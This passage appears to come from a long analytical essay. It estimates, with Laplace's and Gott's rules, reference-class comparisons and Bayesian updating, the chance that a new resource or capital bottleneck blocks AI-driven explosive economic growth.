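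Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott drew the wrong conclusion from a true statement. In a large group of dogs of all ages, about half will be in the first half of their lives. But this does not mean that a particular dog has an even chance of doubling its present age. Once we know its age, we have to forecast its remaining life from what we know about how long dogs live.

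Caves tested this in 1999. He listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department and picked the six older than ten. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, with odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule, taking the bets would have earned Gott $3,000 on average. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

According to Caves, we can use Gott's rule to make predictions only if the prior probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T². This is reasonable when nobody can identify a typical duration, but plainly wrong for dogs, whose typical lifespan is known. Sevilla and Erdil support their virtual success partly with a simplified version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours patterns a short computer program can produce. Their version gives a weight of 1/k² to a run of k steps without an event.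 This is the same assumption, so the agreement between these arguments is weaker support than it seems.

Gott's rule also adds no support to the 40% for bottlenecks. It applies to something still in progress, such as a run of acceleration that no limit has yet interrupted, but the past acceleration ended about a century ago. The two calculations give the same number because both use k = 1, which can come from one completed wait with no virtual success or from an unfinished wait plus one virtual success.

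Caves's warning about known scales still applies. The historical record gives no typical distance between bottlenecks, but knowing how much energy or land is available gives a forecaster a scale to use, much as knowing how long dogs usually live helps in predicting how long a particular dog will live.

### Objections to virtual successes

Adding a virtual success makes low rates unlikely by assumption. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge this and warn that the rule is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. The flat prior that corresponds to one virtual success gives ten times as much weight to rates between 1 and 10 per order of magnitude as to rates between 0.1 and 1, which few people would believe about the economy before seeing the data.

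*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes a similar objection to Laplace's original prior. That prior treats a probability between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed and hardly any succeed exactly 34.56% of the time. After twelve successes in a row, Laplace's rule gives a 93% chance of another. The paper's alternative, which allows for processes that always produce the same result, gives 98%. With more than about a thousand observations, such differences disappear.

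Laplace's prior also assigns zero probability to an event never happening. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* describes this as denying, without evidence, that any general law is true. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys solved the problem by assigning some prior probability to the law itself.

A growth forecaster can likewise allow for the possibility that there is no limit between growth of 3% and 30% a year. If the forecaster gives this a probability of one quarter and uses the 40% otherwise, the chance of a bottleneck falls to 30%. The forecaster can't get that quarter from the record and has to base it on other knowledge about the economy. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using such knowledge where it exists. They point to a method of Davidson's that takes the starting probability from similar past cases, though they found his choice of one virtual success less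 well justified.

Setting aside some probability in this way makes sense only for a limited stretch of acceleration. Growth can't speed up forever, so the chance of meeting a limit must eventually reach 100%.

### How little one event tells

With k = 1, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 0.03 and 2 bottlenecks per order of magnitude. The chance of a bottleneck before growth becomes ten times faster is 3% at the bottom of that range and 86% at the top. The 40% is an average over the possible rates.

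With k = 2, the range is about 0.24 to 3.2, and the chance of a bottleneck is between 21% and 96%. The virtual success raises the bottom of the range sevenfold, although it adds no evidence.

Since the estimate is based on so little data, new evidence should change it considerably. If growth accelerated tenfold without meeting a bottleneck, T would rise to 2.5, and the chance of meeting one in the following order of magnitude would fall from 40% to 29%. If a second bottleneck instead appeared after half an order of magnitude, the count would be two in 2 orders of magnitude. The chance of a third in the next order of magnitude, once the economy had overcome the second, would then be 56%.

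The formula also applies to smaller accelerations, cases that Erdil and Besiroglu did not work out. The table starts from growth of 3% a year.

| Growth rises to | Acceleration in orders of magnitude | Chance of a bottleneck first, k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 0.30 | 17% | 24% | 31% |
| 10% a year | 0.52 | 26% | 36% | 45% |
| 15% a year | 0.70 | 32% | 44% | 53% |
| 30% a year | 1.00 | 40% | 54% | 64% |
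| 300% a year | 2.00 | 57% | 72% | 82% |

More than half of the risk on the way to 30% comes before growth reaches 10% a year, because 10% is more than halfway there on a logarithmic scale. A bottleneck becomes more likely than not once growth reaches about 95% a year if k = 1, or about 12.5% if k = 2. The last row is the least reliable, since Sevilla and Erdil advise against using the rule when the forecast spans a much larger range than the record.

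All these figures give the chance that a bottleneck appears, which is not quite the chance that explosive growth never happens. An economy might reach 12% a year, stay there for decades, and then find a way past the limit, as happened when coal replaced firewood.

### Is the rate constant?

The formula assumes that each tenfold increase in the growth rate is equally risky, so going from 3% to 30% is as risky as going from 0.1% to 1%. One event is not enough to test this assumption.

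There are good reasons to expect the risk to rise. Limits on how fast people can open a mine or raise a child don't affect an economy that doubles every few centuries, but several could start to constrain one that doubles every few years. But there are also reasons to expect the risk to fall, because a richer economy has more scientists and more substitutes. For example, chemists found a new source of nitrogen much faster than medieval farmers could have.

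The forecast is sensitive to this assumption. Suppose the rate of bottlenecks started at zero among early farmers and has risen in proportion to the acceleration since then. The total risk between two points then depends on the difference between their squares. The past acceleration counts as 1.5², or 2.25 units of exposure, and the next order of magnitude as 2.5² − 1.5², or 4 units. With k = 1, the chance of a bottleneck becomes

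1 − 1/(1 + 4/2.25) = 64%

If the rate has instead fallen with the square root of the acceleration, the chance is 23%. Both patterns are compatible with a single bottleneck at the end of the record. Applying the formula to exposure in other units, such as years or growth in output, means making another assumption about how the risk has changed.

### Are bottlenecks independent?

In a Poisson process, one bottleneck doesn't change the chance of another, except by changing our estimate of the rate. If several bottlenecks share a cause, counting them separately exaggerates the evidence.

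A test of Laplace's rule in mathematics has the same difficulty. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (Sempere, 2022) uses the ages of 206 unsolved conjectures to predict how many would be solved. The rule gave a 90% chance of between 6 and 16 solutions in three years, and a 90% chance of between 23 and 40 in ten. A commenter objected that the conjectures are not independent, so the test is closer to a single observation than to 206. A new method that helps with one conjecture may well help with dozens of others, and the total could then fall far outside the predicted range without being much evidence of how the rule performs in other fields.

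The historical limits on growth overlap even more. Treating all five items in the loose count as independent events would give k = 5, with no virtual success added, and a 92% chance of another bottleneck. Merging the overlapping items reduces the count to two and the chance to 64%.

Future limits may also come in groups, like the two limits on population. If growth of 15% a year is too fast for mines, it may also be too fast for power stations and ports. If limits generally come in groups, the record contains one group, and the chance of meeting another is 40%. But overcoming the first limit in a group would not let growth accelerate again, because growth would soon meet the next one.

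The acceleration itself also affects the limits ahead. Erdil and Besiroglu ask about a world where AI has already removed the shortage of labour. The same AI could help engineers find substitutes for other scarce inputs, but it would also make the economy depend much more on chips and electricity, which did not limit growth in farming economies. A formula that uses only the number of past bottlenecks and the distance between them leaves out both effects, which is one reason Erdil and Besiroglu's final estimate differs from their 40%.

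## How the answer changes with the reference class

The 40% chance of a new limit comes from one description of the past, in which growth has sped up by 1.5 orders of magnitude since people settled down to farm and has met one new limit. Other descriptions of the same history are just as true, and putting them into the same formula gives chances from under 1% to 78%.

### Changing one choice at a time

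The formula uses the past exposure, the exposure ahead, and the exponent k, which is the number of past bottlenecks plus any virtual success. The first row of the table shows Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, and each of the other rows changes one choice in it. Exposure is measured in orders of magnitude of acceleration, except in the last row.

| Choice | Past exposure | Exposure ahead | Chance with no virtual success | Chance with one virtual success |
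|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bottleneck since settled farming | 1.5 | 1 | 40% | 64% |
| Start around 5000 BCE | 2 | 1 | 33% | 56% |
| Start with the earliest farmers | 2.8 | 1 | 26% | 46% |
| Start with hunters | 4 | 1 | 20% | 36% |
| Start around 1700 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Count two bottlenecks | 1.5 | 1 | 64% | 78% |
| Count no bottlenecks | 1.5 | 1 | – | 40% |
| Measure in years | 12,000 years | 50 years | 0.4% | 0.8% |

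Starting the count earlier lowers the forecast because the one bottleneck is then spread over more acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu write that growth has accelerated "by many orders of magnitude", which would fit a start in the hunting era better than their own figure of 1.5. But the count of bottlenecks has to cover the same period as the acceleration, and nobody has searched the hunting era for bottlenecks. One missed bottleneck would raise the forecast from 20% to 36%.

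Moving the start from settled farming to 5000 BCE lowers the forecast by only seven or eight percentage points. Counting a second bottleneck raises it by 14 points with a virtual success and 24 without one. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on the number of bottlenecks before refining estimates of early farmers' growth rates.

### Why calendar time is a poor unit

If we count in years, the record contains one bottleneck in about 12,000 years, which puts the chance of another in the next fifty at under 1%. This assumes that a limit was as likely to appear in a year when the economy hardly changed as in a year of rapid change. At the growth rate of the earliest farmers, output needed about 600 years to grow by the proportion it now grows in one. The first tenfold acceleration after 5000 BCE also took about thirteen times as long as the second, so a count in years gives it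 about thirteen times as much weight.

Measuring the rate per calendar year also makes a faster acceleration look safer. If growth rose from 3% to 30% in ten years instead of fifty, the estimated chance of a bottleneck would fall from 0.4% to 0.08%, because fewer years would pass. But a faster acceleration should be riskier, because mines take years to open and suppliers would have less time to respond. Counting from 1700 raises the chance to 13% for a fifty-year acceleration, but the chance for a ten-year one is still lower, at 3%.

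Years are a sensible unit for dangers that don't depend on the economy. A huge volcanic eruption, for example, is about as likely in a century of slow growth as in a century of fast growth, though it would be a shock rather than a bottleneck.

### Measuring output

The reader who disputed Forethought's claim that resources had never capped growth also suggested a way to quantify the argument. Output has grown by 4 to 5 orders of magnitude in the past ten thousand years, and a bit more than half of those came after the Industrial Revolution. Based on this record, the reader thought a resource bottleneck would be surprising within the next tenfold rise in output, and less than 50% likely but not particularly surprising within the next thousandfold rise.

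The reader gave no formula, but the rule that Sevilla and Erdil recommend for a record with no events fits these judgments well. With a past exposure of 4.5 orders of magnitude and k = 1, the chance of a resource bottleneck is

1 − 1/(1 + 1/4.5) = 18% over the next tenfold rise

1 − 1/(1 + 3/4.5) = 40% over the next thousandfold rise

An exposure of 4 orders of magnitude gives 20% and 43%, and an exposure of 5 gives 17% and 38%. Starting the record at the Industrial Revolution reduces the exposure to about 2.5 and gives 29% and 55%, so the reader's "less than 50%" holds only with the longer record.

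This 40% is the chance that a shortage of resources stops growth from continuing as before while output rises a thousandfold. It matches only by coincidence Erdil and Besiroglu's 40%, which is the chance that a limit of any kind appears before the growth rate rises tenfold. Output can rise a thousandfold without any acceleration, in about 234 years at a steady 3% a year.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, the growth rate rose by 1.5 orders of magnitude between the start of farming and the population bottleneck. The reader mistook this for the amount the economy grew. In Roodman's series, output grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 orders of magnitude, between 10,000 BCE and 1960. With one bottleneck over that period, the chance of another in the next tenfold rise in output is 21%. Using 1.5 instead of 3.7 would almost double that chance.

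To convert between the two measures, we need to know how much output rises as growth speeds up. Roodman estimated that an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast. Growth would then be ten times faster once output had risen 66-fold, or by 1.8 orders of magnitude. If this relationship always held, the choice of measure would make no difference, because past and future exposure would change in the same proportion. For example, 3.7 orders of magnitude of output growth behind us and 1.8 ahead give a 33% chance, the same as 2 orders of magnitude of acceleration behind us and 1 ahead.

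The lower figure of 18% therefore has other causes. Output has grown ninefold since 1960 without accelerating, and including that growth in the record lowers the chance from 33% to 29%. Looking ahead to a tenfold rise in output instead of a 66-fold one lowers it further, to 18%. The question also now covers only resources. The exponent is still 1, but it now comes from a virtual success instead of the population bottleneck.

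The estimate also depends on how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose the growth rate climbs from 3% to 30%, rising by the same proportion each year. Output rises tenfold on the way if the climb takes about 21 years, and a thousandfold if it takes about 64. The chance of meeting a resource limit before explosive growth is then 18% for the quick climb and 40% for the slow one, because the quick climb needs less land, ore and energy. But a quick climb is more likely to meet limits on how fast people can build things, so no single unit suits both kinds of limit.

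The count of zero is also disputable. The reader first suggested land as a past limit, then wondered whether the real shortage was energy, since a larger Earth that only absorbed more sunlight might have been almost as useful as one with more of everything. If energy from plants qualifies as a past limit on growth, the count is one. With that event and a virtual success, the two forecasts rise to 33% and 64%.

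### The reference class problem

The probability of an event can depend on how we describe it. Suppose we want the chance that a particular sixty-year-old woman, who smokes and runs marathons, will live to eighty. Statistics for women, smokers and marathon runners would give three different answers.

People usually see this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens within a class, and many consider it fatal to their view. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other main theories of probability face the same problem in different forms. The classical theory, for instance, requires someone to decide how to divide the possibilities into equally likely cases. The two seismologists who got different answers from Laplace's rule had run into this problem. The time-invariant rule removes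 their disagreement, but a forecaster using it still has to choose between years, output and acceleration.

Hájek answers that every probability is conditional on something. A person has one chance of reaching eighty given that she smokes and another given that she runs, and neither is her one true chance. He concedes that this does not settle which of them should guide a decision.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For the sixty-year-old woman, that might be female smokers who exercise. For economic growth, the narrowest relevant class would be accelerations that began when machines replaced human labour throughout the economy, but that class has no members yet. A broader class, such as fifty-year periods since farming began, has 240 members, but hardly any resemble such an acceleration.

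### What outside views have going for them

The usual defence of outside views comes from research on how people plan. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Their forecasts are too bold because they imagine a plan going well, and they are too timid about risk because they judge each gamble alone and overlook how gains and losses even out over many gambles. In Kahneman's textbook team, the curriculum expert rated the group slightly below average, so it had no special reason to expect to do better than similar teams had.

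*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) applies this idea to large construction projects. A planner collects similar finished projects, checks how far their costs exceeded the original estimates, and adjusts the new estimate to match. If half of comparable railways had cost at least 40% more than planned, a planner who wanted even odds of staying within budget would add 40%. In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use the method alongside traditional ones, especially for non-routine projects.

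The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* contrasts this with the common practice of adding a fixed reserve, often 10%, without any particular justification. It calls Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random outcomes for the parts of a project, only a "semi outside view". The ranges for those parts often come from the planners, so the simulation can reproduce their optimism.

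Construction planners have many past projects to learn from, but their estimates still depend on the reference class they choose. *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (Välilä, 2024) describes the database that Flyvbjerg helped to build as the largest source of data on how major investment projects turn out. Grouping American transit lines by features such as length, number of stations and amount of tunnel changes the range of overruns a planner should expect.

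The psychological research is a good reason to distrust a confident model of AI-driven growth that leaves no room for surprises, but it is much weaker support for any particular number. Planners compared thousands of forecasts with outcomes and found that outside views work. Nobody can do that for bottlenecks, and a growth forecaster has only one or two of them, too few to give a range.

### How long will industrial growth last?

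Naudé asks how long industrial civilisation and humanity will last, and dates the start of the industrial period to 1700. He applies several methods to the same history and gets very different answers.

| Method | What ends | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule, counting from 1700 | Industrial civilisation | 8 to 12,714 years, with 95% probability |
| Counting births, at today's birth rate | Humanity | 873 years, with 50% probability |
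| Counting births, with falling fertility | Humanity | About 3,500 years, with 50% probability |
| Waste heat, if energy use grows by 2.3% a year | Growth on Earth | Under 400 years |
| Waste heat, if output grows by 35% a year | Growth on Earth | About 26 years |

The widest range comes from Gott's rule, which gives a 95% chance that the time left is between 1/39 of industrial civilisation's present age and 39 times that age. An age of 326 years gives the range in the table. Naudé also cites a claim that capitalism began on Madeira around 1450, which would give a range of 15 to about 22,500 years.

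Naudé uses the midpoint of the upper limit, about 6,500 years, as an average lifetime for technological civilisations. This misreads the rule, which gives a 50% chance that industrial civilisation ends within the next 326 years and less than a 5% chance that it lasts another 6,500 years.

The estimates from births use the same reasoning but count births instead of time. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so on this argument there is an even chance that no more than another 117 billion will be. At 134 million births a year, that would take 873 years. If fertility everywhere fell to European levels, it would take about four times as long. These figures concern the end of humanity, and growth could stop long before then.

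The waste heat estimates use physics instead of a base rate. All the energy people use ends up as heat. At 2.3% growth a year, energy use would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs within 400 years, and the oceans would boil after about 414. Naudé calculates that the oceans would boil after about 26 years if artificial superintelligence raised economic growth to 35% a year. But his assumption about how closely energy use follows output implies that energy use would grow by 31.5% a year, and at that rate the oceans would boil after 30 years.

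Faster growth shortens the time to the boiling point from four centuries to three decades, but in both cases energy use has to grow about 12,000-fold, or by 4.1 orders of magnitude. For a limit of this kind, the amount of growth is clearly a better unit than time.

None of these figures is the probability of a bottleneck in the sense used here, since growth could stop accelerating soon and still continue for centuries. But they are a useful warning, because the estimates for industrial growth range from under 400 years to almost 13,000, mainly because of the choice of method.

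### Choosing a class by its causes

One remedy is to pick past cases with the same causes. Erdil and Besiroglu do this when they consider whether regulation could hold back AI. They expect control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, because countries would gain so much from AI, including a military advantage. Arms control has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, so they think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Someone who compared AI to nuclear power would expect regulation to hold it back much more.

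The cause of a bottleneck suggests which unit to use when estimating the rate. Shortages of land or energy depend on the size of the economy, so output is the natural unit. Acceleration fits better for delays in opening mines or training workers, which depend on how fast the economy is changing.

If people had fewer children because they got richer, the natural measure is income per person. In Roodman's series, it has risen by 1.4 orders of magnitude since farming began. If a fixed number of people shared a 66-fold rise in output, their incomes would rise by another 1.8 orders of magnitude. With one past change in behaviour, the fall in births, and no virtual success, the chance of another is 1.8/(1.4 + 1.8), or 56%. This estimate is higher than the others because explosive growth would take incomes much further beyond past experience than it would total output.

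A forecaster must know the cause of a limit before choosing the reference class, which is impossible for limits nobody has thought of. A forecaster who chooses the class after seeing the results can also find a plausible cause for almost any answer.

### Averaging over classes

A forecaster who can't decide between classes can give each a weight and take the weighted average. The weights here are illustrative. Every row gives the chance of a bottleneck of any kind before growth becomes ten times faster, with no virtual success.

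| Reference class | Weight | Chance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bottleneck in 1.5 orders of acceleration | 30% | 40% | 12.0 |
| One bottleneck in 2 orders of acceleration | 30% | 33% | 10.0 |
| Two bottlenecks in 2 orders of acceleration | 20% | 56% | 11.1 |
| One bottleneck in 4.5 orders of output, with 1.8 ahead | 15% | 29% | 4.3 |
| One bottleneck in 12,000 years, with 50 ahead | 5% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
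| **Average** | **100%** | | **37%** |

The average is fairly stable. Raising the weight on two bottlenecks from 20% to 50%, and reducing the other weights in proportion, brings it to 44%. Adding a virtual success to every row has a larger effect, bringing it to 57%. The choice of formula therefore still matters after averaging over classes.

The reader's 18% can't go into this table because it covers only resources and only a tenfold rise in output. Combining it with estimates for different questions would give a number with no clear meaning.

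It is better to divide the weight between units first, and then between the versions of each, than to weight every version equally. With equal weights, splitting acceleration into five versions with different start dates would give it five times the influence of output. Ideally the weights would reflect how well each class had predicted earlier bottlenecks, but one or two cases are too few to judge that well.

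### Starting from a better prior

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed another approach for the different question of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He defines AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the basic model, in which each calendar year is one attempt to build AGI and every attempt has the same unknown chance of success.

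When researchers began trying in 1956, Laplace's rule would have given them a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson thought this far too optimistic, because milestones took more than fifty years on average even in the best examples of rapid technological progress he could find. He preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

His method has four inputs: the chance of success in the first trial, the number of virtual successes, when the trials start, and the definition of a trial. According to a summary by Open Philanthropy, he chose them using common sense and relevant reference classes. He called the result semi-informative because it uses some outside knowledge but ignores the details of AI research.

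The same idea works for bottlenecks. Before looking at the growth record, the forecaster chooses a probability p that a bottleneck appears in the first order of magnitude of acceleration. With one virtual success, this is equivalent to adding (1 − p)/p orders of virtual exposure to the record. If p is 20%, the virtual exposure is 4, and the record of one bottleneck in 1.5 orders becomes two in 5.5. The chance of another in the next order is then

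1 − 1/(1 + 1/5.5)² = 28%

| Chance in the first order, before seeing the record | Virtual exposure | Chance in the next order, after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 17% |
| 20% | 4 | 28% |
| 50% | 1 | 49% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 100% | 0 | 64% |

The last row matches the 64% from the ordinary rule with a virtual success. Using that rule therefore amounts to being certain, before seeing any evidence, that a bottleneck would appear in the first order of magnitude. Few people would accept that assumption if it were explicit, which is a strong reason to prefer a lower number.

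The table also shows that the final probability depends mostly on the starting one, and that the record adds little. Someone who starts at 10% ends at 17%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at 49%. To choose a starting probability, Davidson could look at how long other ambitious technologies took, but there is no similar list of world economies.

His method also leaves the forecaster to choose the unit and start date, since two of its four inputs are the definition of a trial and the date when trials begin. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he sometimes adjusted the inputs based on what final probability seemed reasonable. This can catch absurd assumptions, but the result then partly restates what the forecaster already believed. He later acknowledged that knowing AGI had not yet arrived might have made his starting probabilities too low. A growth forecaster who already knows about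 the population bottleneck could make the opposite mistake and set the starting probability too high.

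## Combining the base rate with evidence about particular constraints

The 40% base rate doesn't include what we know about the land, energy and factories that exist today. After looking at these, Erdil and Besiroglu judged it "unlikely" that a shortage of such inputs would block explosive growth. They define "unlikely" as a probability between 10% and 33%. They described the evidence, called it somewhat ambiguous, and concluded without a calculation that the probability was substantially below 40%.

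### Appearing and blocking

The chance that a bottleneck appears is different from the chance that it keeps growth below 30% a year. A limit that keeps growth from rising above 50% a year is a bottleneck, but explosive growth has begun by then. With k = 1, there is a 57% chance that a bottleneck appears before growth reaches 300% a year. This includes a 17% chance that it appears only after growth has passed 30%.

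If a quarter of economies that stall below 30% growth later get past the limit, the chance that a new limit permanently blocks explosive growth is three quarters of 40%, or 30%.

Output can also jump even if growth can't keep accelerating. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, machines take over 90% of all tasks and can do almost unlimited amounts of them, while all the workers move to the remaining 10%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output rises 100-fold before the shortage of workers limits it again. If that took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu expect that a rapid build-up of digital workers could produce explosive growth for some time, even if shortages of land or energy later stopped it.

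### Room in energy and land

Erdil and Besiroglu compare the 4 × 10^13 watts that people use with 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight, which leaves room for energy use to grow about a thousandfold. Newer figures in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) leave room for it to grow about 8,600-fold, or 3.9 orders of magnitude. The paper puts world energy demand at 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth at about 5.5 million exajoules a year.

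Nobody could capture all of that sunlight, because only about half of it reaches the surface and most of that falls on the sea. Solar panels that covered a tenth of all land and turned a fifth of the light into electricity would supply about 25 times present energy use (1.4 orders of magnitude more). Nuclear power would add to this, but the practical limit is still much lower than the physical maximum.

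Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Built-up land could therefore expand 67-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. But farms and forests cover more than four fifths of habitable land, and building only on the rest would allow about a tenfold expansion.

These limits matter less if growth accelerates quickly, because output then rises less before growth reaches 30%. If output needs land in fixed proportion, room for a tenfold expansion is enough for growth to climb steadily to 30% over 21 years, and room for a 67-fold expansion is enough for a climb of about 39 years. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly conclude that land and energy would still permit explosive growth if the shift to full automation took 20 years or less. A slower climb could use up the room, but it would also give people decades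 to build taller, raise crop yields and waste less energy.

### The threshold of 0.68

Fixed inputs can stop the acceleration long before they run out. If AI made it possible to accumulate labour, natural resources would be the main fixed input. Because their share is small, returns to scale on the other inputs would be about 0.95, well above the 0.68 needed for growth to accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu call this reasonably good evidence that growth would accelerate for at least some period, though they concede that it might be short.

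The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) disputes the threshold, which depends on the returns to research staying at about 0.32. The essay predicts that those returns will fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. If they halved to 0.16, the threshold would rise to 0.84, still below 0.95. To stop the acceleration, they would have to fall by more than four-fifths, to below 0.05.

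A rise in the share of natural resources is a more serious danger. If the share reached 34%, as in the earlier example of a hard-to-replace input, returns would be 0.66, just below the threshold. Growth could then start to accelerate without reaching 30%.

The essay also questions whether returns to scale in one firm add up to returns to scale for the whole economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits in finding better ways to make pizza, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and what it learned may not help with those. This is a fair criticism of treating technology as a single number, but it is weaker against the argument from digital workers, which doesn't need increasing returns.

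### Investment delays and China

Machines and buildings could also become a bottleneck if people can't build them quickly enough. To test this, Erdil and Besiroglu let investment respond to savings with a delay. Their equations imply

g₀ = g × (1 + gD)

Here g is the growth rate with the delay, g₀ is the rate without it, and D is the average delay in years. Both rates compound continuously, so growth of 30% a year corresponds to a g of 0.26. To grow by 30% a year with a two-year delay, an economy must be productive enough to grow by 49% a year without the delay. With a five-year delay, that figure rises to 83%.

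In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, the growth rate falls to about 62% of what it would otherwise be, which they consider small compared with the other uncertainties. That is reasonable for an economy that could otherwise double every year, but not for one that would otherwise only just reach 30% annual growth.

They also point to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest. Explosive growth of 30% would be only twice that peak, and AI could help to plan and build the new capital. On a logarithmic scale, 15% is 70% of the way from 3% to 30%. If the whole world could reach 15% without meeting a new limit, the chance of meeting one between 15% and 30% would be only 12%.

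China's record supports a much weaker conclusion, because Chinese firms could copy existing technology and buy machines, ore and fuel from a world economy that was growing far more slowly. The world as a whole can't import what it lacks. China does show that construction and training can keep up with growth of 10% to 15% in a very large country, which is useful evidence about delays but weak evidence about resources.

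### Updating the 40%

Bayes' theorem can turn such judgments into a number. A probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3 that a bottleneck will appear. Suppose we would find evidence like this in 90% of cases where no bottleneck is near and in 30% of cases where one is. The evidence is then three times likelier if no bottleneck is near, so the odds become 2 to 9, and the probability is

2 / (2 + 9) = 18%

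This falls within Erdil and Besiroglu's range, but the factor of three is only an illustration. A factor of 1.3 lowers 40% to 33%, and a factor of 6 lowers it to 10%. Their word "unlikely" is therefore consistent with anything from very weak to fairly strong evidence.

| Starting probability | Evidence twice as likely if a bottleneck is near | Evidence twice as likely if none is near | Evidence three times as likely if none is near |
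|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 50% | 20% | 14% |
| 40% | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 54% | 70% | 37% | 28% |
| 64% | 78% | 47% | 37% |

A forecaster should adjust the base rate only for evidence it doesn't already reflect, to avoid counting the same history twice. The base rate already reflects the fact that coal, oil and metals did not stop the past acceleration, so the fact that old resource scares proved wrong is not a reason to lower it again. The amount of land and energy still available for growth today is mostly new information. China's fast growth is too, because the base rate uses only world totals.

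The threshold of 0.68 is harder to classify. It comes from modern research data, but it matters only if the semi-endogenous model is right. Economists trust that model partly because it fits the history of acceleration and levelling, so someone who doubts that history should have less confidence in both the base rate and the threshold.

Double counting can also raise the estimate. The 40% covers new limits of any kind, but Erdil and Besiroglu use it for inputs such as land, energy and capital. They assess regulation, slow automation and other objections separately. A forecaster who keeps the full 40% for inputs and adds a separate risk for each of these objections may count some limits twice.

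Adding up the objections as if they were independent can also overstate the chance that at least one of them blocks explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu rate five of the nine objections they consider as unlikely to block it and four as very unlikely, which means 1% to 10%. If each of the five had a 20% chance, each of the four had a 5% chance, and all were independent, there would be only a 27% chance that none of them blocked it. Erdil and Besiroglu put that chance at about even, partly because they think AI that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others.

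### How fast industry could copy itself

Newer research estimates how quickly machines could make more machines if people were no longer needed. Forethought estimated that once AI controlled robots as well as people control their own bodies, the number of robots could at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

The first of its two methods compares factories' output with their physical capital. American manufacturing produces goods worth about half its physical capital each year, so it could in principle double that capital in two years. Running factories day and night under better management might reduce this to a year or less.

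The second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But today's price spreads the cost of the robot factory over many years, while such fast growth would require new factories almost at once. Accounting for the new factories lengthens the estimate to one to two years, and cheap AI engineers and managers shorten it to about one. Forethought describes the note as rough and trusts the second method less. The estimates are also for robots and factories, which could multiply much faster than total output grows.

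*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) covers the whole production chain, using government tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. It combines these with data on the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out to calculate the highest rate at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest everything. The calculation assumes that robots and computers do all the work but that technology otherwise stays the same.

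The table converts the results to growth per year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with realistic downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 84% | 134% |
| Robots and computing cost money | 75% | 120% |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 67% | 101% |
| New equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 57% | 80% |
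| People consume part of the output | 26% | 38% |

The post concludes that if AI automates everything, no combination of resource constraints and construction delays can bring growth down to the few percent that most economists expect. The table supports this, but it is much weaker evidence that growth would stay above the 30% threshold. Once people consume roughly half of what they could reinvest, growth is just below 30% with today's working hours and just above it with longer hours.

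This makes the speed at which industry can copy itself a plausible new bottleneck. With fixed technology, the growth rate would rise to a maximum and stay there. Whether that blocked explosive growth would depend on savings and working hours. Better technology would raise the maximum. Competition might also raise it, because a country that reinvested more would soon outgrow its rivals.

The economy would also have to change a great deal before it could grow at these rates. Machinery would need to rise from 1.1% of American output to about 17%, which would probably take several years, according to the post. Switching from fossil fuels to solar power and batteries would reduce the 120% in the second row to 57%, and switching to nuclear power would reduce it to 65%. A switch of this kind is likely, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining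 oil.

Metals matter less than oil in this calculation. Copper is the most worrying metal because miners already dig ore that is only about 0.5% copper. In an economy ten times larger, the worst ore in use might contain 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the wires and motors would be somewhat bulkier. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital, the maximum would fall only from 120% to 116%.

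### Weak links

The strongest case for slower growth comes from economists who doubt that AI will soon automate everything. Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a chain of tasks that all have to be done in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call the slowest tasks weak links, because unlimited output of the others can't make up for them. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes it harder to substitute one task for another than in Erdil and Besiroglu's example.

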